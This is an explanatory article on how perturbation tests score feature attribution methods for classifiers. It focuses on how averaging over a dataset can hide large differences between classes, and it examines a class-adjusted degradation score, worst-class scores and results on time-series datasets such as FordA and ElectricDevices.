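# Average and per-class scores in evaluating explanation methods: when a strong average comes from a few classes

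## How perturbation tests score an explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "sheep" or "cow", or engine recordings into "faulty" or "normal". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and the millions of numbers a network learns in training do not directly show why it put a particular input in a particular class. An attribution method is meant to explain this by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a time point, a word) a score for its influence on the model's prediction. For an image, the scores can be displayed as a picture called a saliency map, or heatmap.

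Dozens of attribution methods exist and they often disagree, so researchers need a way to test them. The most popular test is to alter the features that a method ranks highest, measure how far the prediction falls, and average the result over a dataset. A high average can come from one or a few classes while the prediction barely falls for the rest.

### Classifiers and attribution methods

For each input, a classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function usually turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A model that classifies engine recordings might output 0.90 for "faulty" and 0.10 for "sound". With two classes, lowering one probability raises the other by the same amount.

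Five attribution methods come up repeatedly in what follows:

- Gradients: a feature's score is the rate at which the output for a class changes when that feature changes very slightly.
- Integrated Gradients: the method adds up those rates along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros or all black, to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance each feature travels.
- SmoothGrad: the method averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.
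- Gradient SHAP: the method averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs, again multiplied by the difference between the two.
- Feature occlusion: the method covers a feature or a patch of features and takes the resulting drop in the output as the score.

These methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, trace many of the disagreements to choices that users seldom see, such as the reference input. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The choice of reference alone can badly distort an explanation. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, however much they matter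 to the prediction, because their values are the same as the reference.

### Why researchers alter the input

An explanation of a trained neural network usually can't be scored by comparing it with a correct one. As Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, no ground truth of "perfect" attribution scores is available.

Human judgement is a poor substitute, since an explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. A saliency map that highlights the road is then correct, but it scores lower when compared with a box that a person drew around the car. Another option is to build artificial data with a known pattern planted in each class. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive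 analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, object that a well-trained model may need only a fraction of the planted pattern, so a method that correctly identifies exactly that fraction gets a low score.

A perturbation test avoids both problems by measuring the model's output. If the prediction depends on the top-ranked features, destroying their information should lower the predicted probability quickly, while destroying the information in the bottom-ranked features should barely change it.

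*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first general test of this kind. It extended a procedure from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which flipped pixels in images where every pixel was either black or white. Samek and colleagues divided colour photographs into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their attribution scores, and replaced the top 100, about 15.7% of each image, one after another with random values. They repeated this for 5,040 images from each of three collections and averaged the fall in the model's output. On one of the collections, maps made from plain gradients did worse than a random ordering of the patches.

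### One test, step by step

An attribution method first scores the relevance of every feature in a single instance (one image or one recording). The researcher then replaces features step by step in two copies of the input, starting with the most relevant features in one copy (MoRF) and the least relevant in the other (LeRF). After each step, the researcher feeds the altered copy to the classifier and records the probability of the class being explained. The probabilities recorded for each order form a perturbation curve.

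The degradation score (DS) condenses the two curves into one number. Schulz and colleagues introduced it in *Restricting the Flow* (2020) as the area between the curves. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, write it as a mean difference over m steps:

DS = (1/m) × Σ (LeRFᵢ − MoRFᵢ), for i = 1 to m

Here LeRFᵢ and MoRFᵢ are the probabilities after step i. As an invented example, suppose an engine recording has 100 time points, the classifier gives "faulty" a probability of 0.90, and each step replaces ten more time points.

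| Step | Time points replaced | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The differences add up to 2.75, and dividing by five steps gives a DS of 0.55. At this point, the two copies have lost opposite halves of the recording. If the test went on to step ten, both would consist entirely of replacement values. With a fixed replacement such as zero, they would be the same input, so the curves would meet. Many tests stop well before that. For example, Baer and colleagues replace 2% of a series at a time and stop at 50%.

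DS runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that removing features with high attribution scores hurt the prediction more than removing those with low scores, as it should for a good attribution. DS would be exactly 1 only if the probability dropped to 0 at the first MoRF step and stayed at 1 through the whole LeRF run. A negative score means that removing the low-scoring features hurt the prediction more. Reversing the ranking in the example would give a DS of −0.55. Šimić and colleagues note that a method that consistently reverses relevance can still be useful, since a user can reverse its ranking.

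A score of zero is harder to interpret. It means that the order of removal made no difference, as happens on average with a random ranking. But a perfect ranking also scores zero if the replacement values barely affect the classifier and both curves stay near 0.90, or if they damage the input so much that both curves drop immediately. Šimić and colleagues saw the second case in their early experiments, where probabilities jumped from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whichever features they altered.

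That collapse is the main argument for running the LeRF order. Only the LeRF curve shows that removing supposedly irrelevant features lowers the probability just as much. On the MoRF curve alone, the collapse looks like an excellent result, because the probability falls as fast as possible.

DS also has a weakness, because it gives a difference at step 5 the same weight as one at step 1. Šimić and colleagues prefer a variant that gives far more weight to the early steps, because those steps involve the features the explanation method ranks highest and lowest.

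The scale also varies between papers. *Restricting the Flow* first rescales each probability p to (p − b)/(t − b), where t is the model's average top probability on the original images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones. Both averages cover the whole validation set, so every class shares the same t and b. With the ResNet-50 network and tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, a random ranking scored 0.000 on this scale, plain gradients 0.002, occlusion with patches of the same size 0.162, Integrated Gradients 0.401 and SmoothGrad 0.485.

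### Deletion and insertion scores

Much of the literature on images also reports two scores from Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion score is the area under the MoRF curve, measured until no original pixel remains. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall early. For the insertion score, the test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance. The score is the area under the rising probability curve, so higher is better.

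Each of these scores uses one curve, while DS uses two. In the engine example, the MoRF curve averages 0.28 and the LeRF curve averages 0.83, and DS is the gap between them. A replacement value that destroyed the prediction as soon as it was used would bring both averages close to 0. The low MoRF average would be an excellent deletion score, but DS would also be close to 0, which is a failure on its scale.

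The scores are still closely related. Gevaert and colleagues observe that inserting the k most important of d features produces the same input as removing the d − k least important ones. If both curves use the same replacement values and cover the whole input, the insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve in reverse, and DS equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon.

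Opinions differ on whether deletion or insertion is more trustworthy. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it and tends to give better scores to more spread-out maps. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists other summaries of the same curves: the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the area under it (AUPC) and the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves (ABPC), though the last is essentially DS under another name.

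### What replaces a removed feature

A classifier needs a value for every pixel or time point, so perturbation tests replace values instead of removing them. The perturbation strategy is the rule for choosing the replacement. Baer and colleagues used the following rules on time series, where xᵢ is the original value at time point i and xᵢ′ is its replacement.

| Strategy | Replacement value |
|---|---|
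| Zero | xᵢ′ = 0 |
| Gaussian noise | xᵢ′ drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the series |
| Uniform noise | xᵢ′ drawn evenly from the range between min(x) and max(x) |
| Sign flip | xᵢ′ = −xᵢ |
| Inversion | xᵢ′ = max(x) − xᵢ |
| Local mean | xᵢ′ = the average of xᵢ and the values just before it, over a window of 10% of the series |
| Constant | xᵢ′ = c, with c between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.5 |

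None of these is neutral. The series in their experiments came from an archive that scales the data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so zero is an average value and a constant of 2 is an extreme one. A local mean smooths away rapid fluctuations but keeps a slow trend. A sign flip preserves the size of every swing and does not change a value of zero. The noise strategies give a slightly different result on every run, which is why Samek and colleagues repeated their test ten times.

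For images, researchers usually replace the removed pixels with zeros, noise, a blurred version of the image or the average colour of the training set. For text, they delete words or set the words' internal representations to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a sentence altered in this way may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output on it may reveal little about how the model handled the original sentence.

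Šimić and colleagues compared 23 strategies and found that none worked best for every dataset and model. The best choice depended on what the model had learned to rely on, and could also depend on the instance's class.

### True class, predicted class and explained class

A single instance can involve up to three different classes. The true class is its label in the dataset, and the predicted class is the one the model gives the highest probability. The explained class is the one whose probability the perturbation curves plot. An attribution method takes the explained class as a separate input, so a researcher can ask for an explanation of any class, including a wrong one. Petsiuk and colleagues did this with a photograph of sheep in which a network had detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

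Most tests explain the predicted class. Baer and colleagues did this, as did Samek and colleagues, who could therefore run the test without labels. All three classes are the same when the model is right, but when it is wrong, a test that explains the predicted class measures how well the attribution accounts for the mistake.

The difference between predicted and true class hardly matters for an average over the whole dataset, but it matters a good deal when the scores are sorted by class. In experiments by Baer and colleagues, one network had an accuracy of 71.6% on the test set of ElectricDevices, a collection of household electricity readings in seven classes. More than a quarter of the test readings would therefore change groups if they were sorted by predicted class instead of true class.

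### From one instance to one number

The test produces one score per instance, and a test set may hold thousands of instances. The scores are usually then averaged. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues reported one average deletion score and one average insertion score for each method and network. On ResNet-50, their method had a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.142 for sliding-window occlusion.

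*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) still follows this practice. It compares fifteen attribution methods on three image collections and two networks. The explained, true and predicted classes were always the same, because the study explained the true class and used only correctly classified images. For each method, the main table gives one mean deletion score and one mean insertion score, with equal weight for each of the six combinations of collection and network. Standard Integrated Gradients scores 0.264 for deletion and 0.277 for insertion. The best method, which averages Integrated Gradients over 16 random-noise references, scores 0.090 and 0.458. Since both scores use the average training colour as the replacement, subtracting deletion from insertion gives an approximate DS of about 0.01 for the standard method and 0.37 for the best one.

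That gap is large enough to leave little doubt about which method did better overall, but that method may not have done better for every class. Kavak and Wachinger drew equal numbers of images from each class, which keeps any one class from dominating by size. But a mean of 0.37 could come from scores near 0.37 in every class, or from high scores in half of the classes and scores near zero in the others. Šimić and colleagues point out that the area under the MoRF curve, averaged over a test set, can look good because a method separates relevant from irrelevant features very well for one specific class. From ImageNet, the largest of the three collections, Kavak and Wachinger took only one image for each of the 1,000 classes, which is too few to estimate the mean score of a class.

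## How class scores are combined into one number

One line of algebra connects the average over a dataset to the scores of its classes. Suppose a test set has n instances in C classes, and n_c of them belong to class c. The class mean score M_c is the average DS of those n_c instances. The average over all instances is then

average DS = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_C M_C, where w_c = n_c / n

The instance-weighted average weights each class's mean score by the class's share of the data. The class-weighted average gives each of the C classes the same weight, 1/C. The two averages match if all classes are the same size or all class means are equal.

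Either average can look good even when the mean score for one class is 0. If two equally large classes have means of 1 and 0, the average is 0.50, which is higher than the best method's score in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison. Class means of 0.50 and 0.50, or 0.90 and 0.10, would give the same average.

Class scores can also cancel out. If a method's mean score is 0.30 in one class and −0.30 in another, the two average to zero, the same score as a random ranking, even though the method ranks features usefully in the first class and roughly backwards in the second.

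### How the class mix moves the average

The weights depend on the test set, not the attribution method, and changing them can change the average even if every class mean stays the same. In Wafer, a dataset of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing that Baer and colleagues used in their experiments, 89.2% of the test set belongs to one class. A method that scored 1 on the large class and 0 on the small one would average 0.892. With the scores swapped, it would average 0.108. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 300 test instances from each class.

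A balanced dataset can still end up with unequal class weights if a researcher discards the instances that the model misclassified, because classes with more errors shrink more. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that a conventionally trained network recognised 91.4% of the automobiles but only 62.5% of the cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes. Keeping only the correctly classified photographs would raise the automobiles' share from 10% to 11.7% and cut the cats' share to 8.0%. That distortion is mild, but a second network would make different mistakes, so the two networks' averages would use different class weights.

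The mix of classes can also determine which of two attribution methods ranks higher. Suppose method A scores 0.02 on class 0 and 0.50 on class 1, while method B scores 0.20 and 0.24.

| Share of class 0 in the data | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.452 | 0.236 | A |
| 50% | 0.260 | 0.220 | A |
| 90% | 0.068 | 0.204 | B |

The ranking flips when class 0 makes up about 59% of the data. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that A is better on one dataset and B on another, even though the datasets differ only in the number of instances per class.

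A reversal like this requires each method to score higher than the other in at least one class. If one method scores higher in every class, it also has the higher average under any class weights, as long as both methods use the same weights. Averages from different papers may use different weights. Suppose method P scores 0.10 on class 0 and 0.60 on class 1, while method Q scores 0.05 and 0.50. If one paper tests P on data that are 90% class 0, P averages 0.15. If another paper tests Q on data that are 10% class 0, Q averages 0.455. Q then has the higher average even though P scores higher in both classes, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

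### Choosing the weights

Researchers who measure classifier accuracy face the same choice. They call the instance-weighted version a micro average and the class-weighted version a macro average. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example with three classes in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 observations right, so the micro average is 80%. But the classifier finds only half of one small class, and the macro average of recall (the share of each class that the classifier recognises) is 74.4%. The macro average makes the weakness easier to see, though the guide notes that only the results for each class can show where it is.

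Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets plain accuracy as an estimate of the chance that the classifier is right about an instance drawn at random from the dataset, and macro recall as an estimate of that chance when a class is drawn at random first and then an instance from it. The two averages of DS can be interpreted the same way. The instance-weighted average is the expected score of a random test instance, and the class-weighted average is the expected score when the class is drawn first.

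Whether to weight classes equally or by how many instances they have depends on what the combined score is for. The class mix in a benchmark often reflects how somebody collected the data, so equal weights make more sense for a general comparison of attribution methods. For a system already in use, with a known mix of cases, the instance-weighted average shows the test result to expect for a typical prediction. Opitz recommends comparing the mix in the test data with the mix expected in the application, and favoring equal weights (macro averages) when the application's mix is uncertain. But with equal weights, a class with a handful of test instances counts as much as one with thousands, even though its mean is much less certain.

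Equal weights also don't always remove the influence of the class mix. Opitz shows that they do for recall but not for precision, which is the share of instances assigned to a class that belong to it. Precision changes when other classes grow, because more of their members are assigned to the class by mistake. The same problem can affect DS. If a researcher groups scores by true class, adding instances of class 1 doesn't change the expected mean of class 0. If the researcher groups them by predicted class, the group for class 0 includes every instance of class 1 that the model mistook for class 0, and the share of these instances grows as class 1 grows. The class-weighted average can then change with the class mix. The effect is negligible for a model that is right 99% of the time, but it could matter for one that is right 70% of the time if the mistakes have different scores from the correct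 predictions.

Opitz also reanalysed a 2017 competition in which the choice of average affected the ranking. The 37 teams built systems that sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by macro recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had a macro recall of 66.9%, but its plain accuracy of 66.4% was the highest of the leading systems. Its recall was also more even across the three classes, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, compared with 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for one of the joint winners.

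Organisers rarely justify such choices. Opitz found that, of 42 overview papers from competitions in the same series, 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their metric, while 73.8% gave either no argument or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

### The class-adjusted score

No choice of weights makes the gap between classes visible. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for it. They call the result the class-adjusted degradation score and write it DS_c, where the c stands for the adjustment and not for a particular class:

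DS_c = mean DS − α × Δ

The penalty Δ is half the mean absolute difference between class means, taken over all pairs of classes:

Δ = ½ × (sum of |M_i − M_j| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

C classes form C(C − 1)/2 pairs, so two classes form one pair and seven form 21. DS runs from −1 to 1, so two class means can differ by as much as 2, and halving the difference keeps Δ between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses α, also between 0 and 1, to set the strength of the penalty. Baer and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments.

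They illustrate the formula with class means of 1 and 0. The mean and Δ are both 0.50, so at α = 1 the adjusted score is 0. In the example of methods A and B, with equally large classes, a penalty of 0.24 lowers A's average from 0.26 to 0.02, and a penalty of 0.02 lowers B's from 0.22 to 0.20, so B now ranks above A.

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on α. A's adjusted score is 0.26 − 0.24α and B's is 0.22 − 0.02α, so A ranks higher as long as α is below about 0.18. There is no obvious way to decide how many points to subtract from the average score for a given class gap, and a researcher who chooses α after seeing the results could often choose which method ranks first.

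The penalty doesn't require extra runs of the model, because the ordinary test already produces a score for every instance. It also works with measures other than DS. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already used a similar measure for explanations in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They studied simple models that imitate a complicated one in order to explain it, and measured fidelity, meaning how closely the imitation matches the original's predictions, separately for groups defined by sex or race. One of their two gap measures is the mean absolute difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups, which is Δ without the factor of one half. The other is the largest amount by which any group falls short of the overall average.

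Balagopalan and colleagues found fidelity gaps of up to 7% between groups in four datasets covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% lower than the average over everyone. They concluded that an average overstates the quality of the explanations some groups receive. The study compared groups of people rather than a classifier's classes, but the arithmetic is the same.

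### What the adjusted score measures

With equally weighted classes and α = 1, the adjusted score has a much simpler meaning than its formula suggests. This follows from the definition alone and doesn't depend on any experiment. For any two numbers a and b, the smaller one is their midpoint minus half the distance between them:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

With two classes, the class-weighted average is the midpoint between the two class means, and Δ is half the distance between them. The adjusted score is therefore the lower of the two means, which is 0.02 for method A and 0.20 for method B.

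With more classes, the same identity holds for every pair and can be averaged over all pairs. Each class appears in the same number of pairs, so the midpoints average to the class-weighted average, and the half-distances average to Δ. The adjusted score is therefore the expected lower score of two different classes drawn at random.

Economists use the same identity to describe incomes. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* defines the Sen mean as the expected lower income of two people drawn at random, and shows that it equals the mean income minus half the expected difference between the two incomes. Dividing that half-difference by the mean gives the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of income inequality. The economists' calculation can draw the same person twice, whereas Δ only compares different classes. This matters when there are two classes, because allowing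 repeats would change the result from the lower class mean to three-quarters of the lower mean plus one-quarter of the higher.

The derivation also shows how much each class counts. In an ordinary average over seven classes, every class has a weight of 1/7. In the adjusted score, the lowest-scoring class has a weight of 6/21 because it is the lower member of all six of its pairs. The next has 5/21, and so on down to zero for the highest. For any number of classes, the lowest counts twice as much as in the ordinary average and the highest doesn't count at all. A smaller α gives weights between these and equal weights. At α = 0.5 with two classes, the lower class counts for 75% and the higher for 25%.

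For three classes, the adjusted score is twice the lowest score plus the middle score, divided by three. Applying this to the recalls in the tweet competition reorders the eight leading systems. The fifth-placed system, which had even recalls, would come first with an adjusted score of 64.9%. The joint winner with uneven recalls would come last with 56.0%. The system that officially came eighth would move up to second, because its recalls were within two percentage points of each other, even though its macro recall was the lowest of the eight. The penalty at α = 1 is strong enough to outweigh differences in the average that the competition's organisers considered decisive.

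### Blind spots of the adjusted score

The adjusted score equals the worst class mean only when there are two classes. With more classes, a single failed class has little influence. If six classes score 0.30 and one scores 0, the class-weighted average is 0.257 and Δ is only 0.043, because 15 of the 21 pairs have no difference. The adjusted score is 0.214, which looks like a sound but slightly weaker result, even though the test found nothing for one class. With 999 classes at 0.30 and one at 0, the average would be 0.2997 and the adjusted score 0.2994.

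The maximum penalty is also lower when there are more classes. With two classes, the scores can differ by as much as 2, which gives a Δ of 1. With seven classes, the most extreme split has three at one end of the scale and four at the other. Only 12 of the 21 pairs then differ, so Δ can't exceed 0.57. With very many classes, the limit is close to 0.5. A Δ of 0.2 is therefore a larger share of the maximum on a seven-class dataset than on a two-class one. Baer and colleagues similarly warn that averaging over pairs may understate the effect on ElectricDevices, their only dataset with more than two classes.

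Using the instance-weighted average in the formula causes a more serious problem, because that average weights classes by size while the penalty treats all pairs of classes equally. If 90% of the data are class 0, method A's average is 0.068 and its penalty is still 0.24, so its adjusted score is −0.172. That is far below both class means, neither of which is negative. If 90% of the data are class 1 instead, the average is 0.452 and the adjusted score is 0.212, about ten times the weaker class's score.

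With unequal weights, the adjusted score can rise when a method gets worse. Suppose method A's score on class 1 dropped from 0.50 to 0.02 on the data that are 90% class 0. Both classes would then score 0.02, the penalty would be zero, and the adjusted score would rise from −0.172 to 0.02. The adjusted score can also fall outside its intended scale. If 90% of the data score −1 and the rest score 1, the average is −0.8, the penalty is 1 and the result is −1.8.

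None of this can happen with equal weights, because no class then has a negative weight. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 instances per class, which kept the weights in their experiments equal, at least by true class. But they recommend the score particularly for imbalanced datasets, and anyone using it on the full test set of such a dataset has to compute the class-weighted average first.

Even with equal weights, two very different methods can have the same adjusted score. At α = 1, the adjusted score is 0 for a method that scores 0 on both classes, and also for a method that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other. The first method orders features no better than chance on average, while the second gets the highest possible score on half of the data.

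This tie resembles a problem in research on the fairness of algorithms. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise "levelling down", which means equalising results between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In cancer screening, for instance, a system could become "fairer" by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. Their objection applies in full to Δ on its own, which is zero for a method that fails equally on every class. The adjusted score with equal weights is less vulnerable because it doesn't reward levelling down, but with two classes and α = 1 it doesn't discourage it either. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for every group instead of equality between groups. In a perturbation test, that would mean setting a minimum score in advance for every class to reach.

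### Worst-class scores, quantiles and full tables

A minimum standard requires knowing the worst class mean, which is simple to report directly. Researchers who study classification accuracy routinely report the worst score. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and an average that weights each group equally, because a method can have a high average while performing badly on small groups. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023), which studies models that match images with written descriptions, makes the same case for classes, because the weakest ones have little effect on the average even when their accuracy is zero.

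The table below compares the summaries on the examples used so far, with equal weights and α = 1. The last row is a larger example with 1,000 classes.

| Class mean scores | Class-weighted average | Penalty Δ | Adjusted score | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 and 0.50 (method A) | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
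| 0.20 and 0.24 (method B) | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Six at 0.30, one at 0 | 0.257 | 0.043 | 0.214 | 0.00 |
| 960 at 0.30, 40 at 0 | 0.288 | 0.012 | 0.276 | 0.00 |

The worst-class score clearly shows the failed class among seven, which is hard to see in the adjusted score. But it reflects only the lowest-scoring class, so it is the same whether one class out of 1,000 fails or all of them do. It is also calculated from the instances of a single class, and the lowest of many class means is likely to be low partly by chance.

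Average accuracy can stay almost the same while accuracy on the worst class changes a lot. *WAT* (2023) studies classifiers that have to withstand deliberately altered images. In one experiment, raising the weight of one class in training from 0.05 to 0.15 increased accuracy on the worst class by 23.1% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.09%, so the improvement would not have been visible from the average alone. Raising the weight further to 0.25 lowered both. *WAT* concludes that a measure has to take account of both average and worst-class accuracy, and proposes one for comparing training methods.

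A low quantile is a compromise for datasets with many classes. The 5th percentile of the class means, for example, is the score that about 95% of the classes reach or exceed. It is less sensitive than the minimum to one class that scores low by chance, but it does not show failures that affect fewer classes than the cut-off. In the last row of the table, 4% of the classes score zero, but the 5th percentile is still 0.30. The average over the worst 5% of classes does show this failure, because it covers the 40 failed classes and ten that did not fail, and comes to 0.06.

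*Embracing Diversity* (2024) reports average accuracy over all classes and over the worst 5%, 10% and 20% of classes for image classifiers that compare each picture with several descriptions per class. As the classifier relied more on the best-matching descriptions and less on the average of them all, accuracy rose both overall and on the worst 5% of classes, with much larger gains on the worst classes. Beyond a certain point, overall accuracy fell while accuracy on the worst classes kept rising. The same happened with the worst 10% and 20%. The best setting therefore depended on which average one wanted to maximise, and no single average would have shown the trade-off.

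Some summaries that work for accuracy don't work for DS. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* and Opitz both suggest geometric or harmonic means over classes, which give low values more influence than an ordinary average does. These means suit quantities that can't be negative, but DS can be negative. The geometric mean multiplies the class scores and takes a root, so two class means of −0.20 would give 0.20, and a method that ranks features backwards in both classes would get a positive score.

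The full table of class means keeps the most information. It is the only one of these summaries that shows which class has the problem, and a reader can compute all the others from it, though the instance-weighted average also requires the class sizes. Opitz recommends reporting results for every class if there are few classes, and the variance over classes if there are many. But tables can get large. Five attribution methods, two networks, six perturbation strategies and the seven classes of ElectricDevices give 420 class means. A table also doesn't produce a winner unless one method is best in every class. If none is, Opitz suggests that a competition could name several winners.

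A class mean is also an average, so only the distribution of scores within the class would show whether it comes from a similar mixture of strong scores and zeros.

### Whether a class gap deserves a penalty

Penalizing gaps between class scores assumes that a good method would have none, which there is reason to doubt. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined the corresponding assumption about predictive models and groups of people in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They showed mathematically that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups because the groups' data differ. For example, one group may contain more cases that are difficult to predict. The presence or absence of a gap is therefore not by itself a reliable sign of a model's quality. They recommend stating assumptions about where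 the differences come from and making comparisons that control for them.

Classes differ by definition, so the objection is at least as strong here. A model might recognise one class by a single spike and another by a pattern spread over the whole recording. Removing a few time points would then ruin the first prediction but hardly affect the second, even with a perfect ranking of the features. Suppose the best achievable scores are 0.50 and 0.20. A perfect method would have an average of 0.35 and, at α = 1, an adjusted score of 0.20. A worse method that scored 0.20 on both classes would have the same adjusted score, because the penalty would cancel the perfect method's advantage on the first class.

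One reply is that the adjusted score serves only as a warning. If it is much lower than the average, a researcher should look at the individual classes, whatever the cause. Baer and colleagues partly use it this way, since they present the penalty as a tool for investigating class effects and recommend a class-by-class analysis alongside it. But they also describe the score as rewarding uniform behaviour across classes and print the highest adjusted scores in bold, which treats it as a criterion for choosing a method or a perturbation strategy. The objection still applies to that use until someone shows that a better method or a better test could have closed the gap.

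Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in a follow-up study with artificial data, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* A gap between class scores is accurate if the method really does explain one class better than another, but misleading if the test creates the gap. The size of Δ doesn't show which is the case.

The derivation suggests a better defence. With two equally weighted classes, the score depends only on the weaker class, so widening the gap by raising the higher class mean never lowers it. One can care about how the weaker class does without believing that the classes ought to be equal, just as one can support a minimum wage without wanting everyone to earn the same. This defence works for the minimum but not for Δ by itself or for the instance-weighted version, and it doesn't help with classes whose best achievable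 scores differ.

With two equally weighted classes, reporting the average beside the adjusted score lets readers recover both class means, though not which class has which. At α = 1, the difference between the two numbers is Δ. Subtracting Δ from the average gives the lower class mean, and adding it gives the higher one. For example, if the adjusted score is 0 and the average is 0.50, the class means must be 1 and 0. If both numbers are 0, both class means must be 0.

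## What per-class scores showed on four time-series datasets

Two years before Baer and colleagues published the class-adjusted score, Schlegel and Keim (2023) sorted perturbation test results by class in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*. They had no score for the difference between classes, but they designed a report format that shows it.

### Counting changed predictions

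Schlegel and Keim combined seven attribution methods with 16 perturbation strategies. Nine of the strategies replace single time points, and seven replace stretches a tenth as long as the series. For each series, they first replaced only the values with the highest attribution scores, then lowered the threshold step by step until the predicted class changed or about three-quarters of the scores lay above the threshold. The test measures whether the prediction flipped and how many values had to be replaced to flip it, not how far the probability fell.

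They summarised each combination of dataset, method and strategy on a one-page "perturbation analysis card". One chart on the card counts the changed and unchanged predictions in each class and shows which class the changed ones moved to. Another shows how many values they had to replace before the prediction changed. The best results were:

| Dataset | Series tested | Predictions changed | Share | Attribution method | Replacement value |
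|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 2,088 | 58.0% | Saliency (a gradient method) | A value below the normal range |
| FordB | 3,636 | 3,472 | 95.5% | KernelSHAP | Zero |
| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | 8,906 | 99.8% | KernelSHAP | The highest value in the dataset |

KernelSHAP estimates each feature's contribution by masking many random combinations of features. A later summary of the study reported that at most about 60% of predictions changed, but that is true only of FordA.

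A total like FordA's can hide a large difference between classes. Class 0 makes up 51.3% of the FordA training set, or about 1,847 series. The 2,088 changes could cover 58% of each class, or all of class 0 and 14% of class 1. Readers can distinguish these cases using the class chart on the card.

For ElectricDevices, Schlegel and Keim did discuss individual classes, writing that KernelSHAP seemed to change predictions in every class except the seventh, and Saliency in every class except the fifth and sixth. The remark about KernelSHAP can't describe its best result, because that result left only 20 series unchanged and even the smallest class has about 500 training series. Still, the two remarks suggest that two methods can fail on different classes of the same dataset.

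On FordB, most predictions changed only after a large part of the series was gone. Schlegel and Keim suspected that their network had learned a narrow range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other, more like an outlier detector than a classifier. If so, series already assigned to that other class should have kept their predictions when damaged. But only 164 series did, and each class has more than 1,700, so the count fits this explanation poorly.

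Without a LeRF run for comparison, many flips may also mean only that the replacement value changes the prediction no matter which time points it replaces. Schlegel and Keim likened the low replacement value that worked best on FordA to an adversarial attack. They also tested on training data, where their networks were 94% to 99% accurate. Test accuracy was 89% on FordA, 70% on FordB and 64% on ElectricDevices.

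### Four datasets, two networks and five methods

Baer and colleagues added Wafer to the same three datasets, but used test data and calculated DS from both orders of removal. FordA and FordB each contain two classes of engine noise recordings, which are 500 time points long. According to *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a study of another kind of explanation, the FordB test recordings come from noisier conditions than the training recordings, which makes them harder to classify. Wafer's two classes are normal and abnormal. The ElectricDevices series have only 96 time points.

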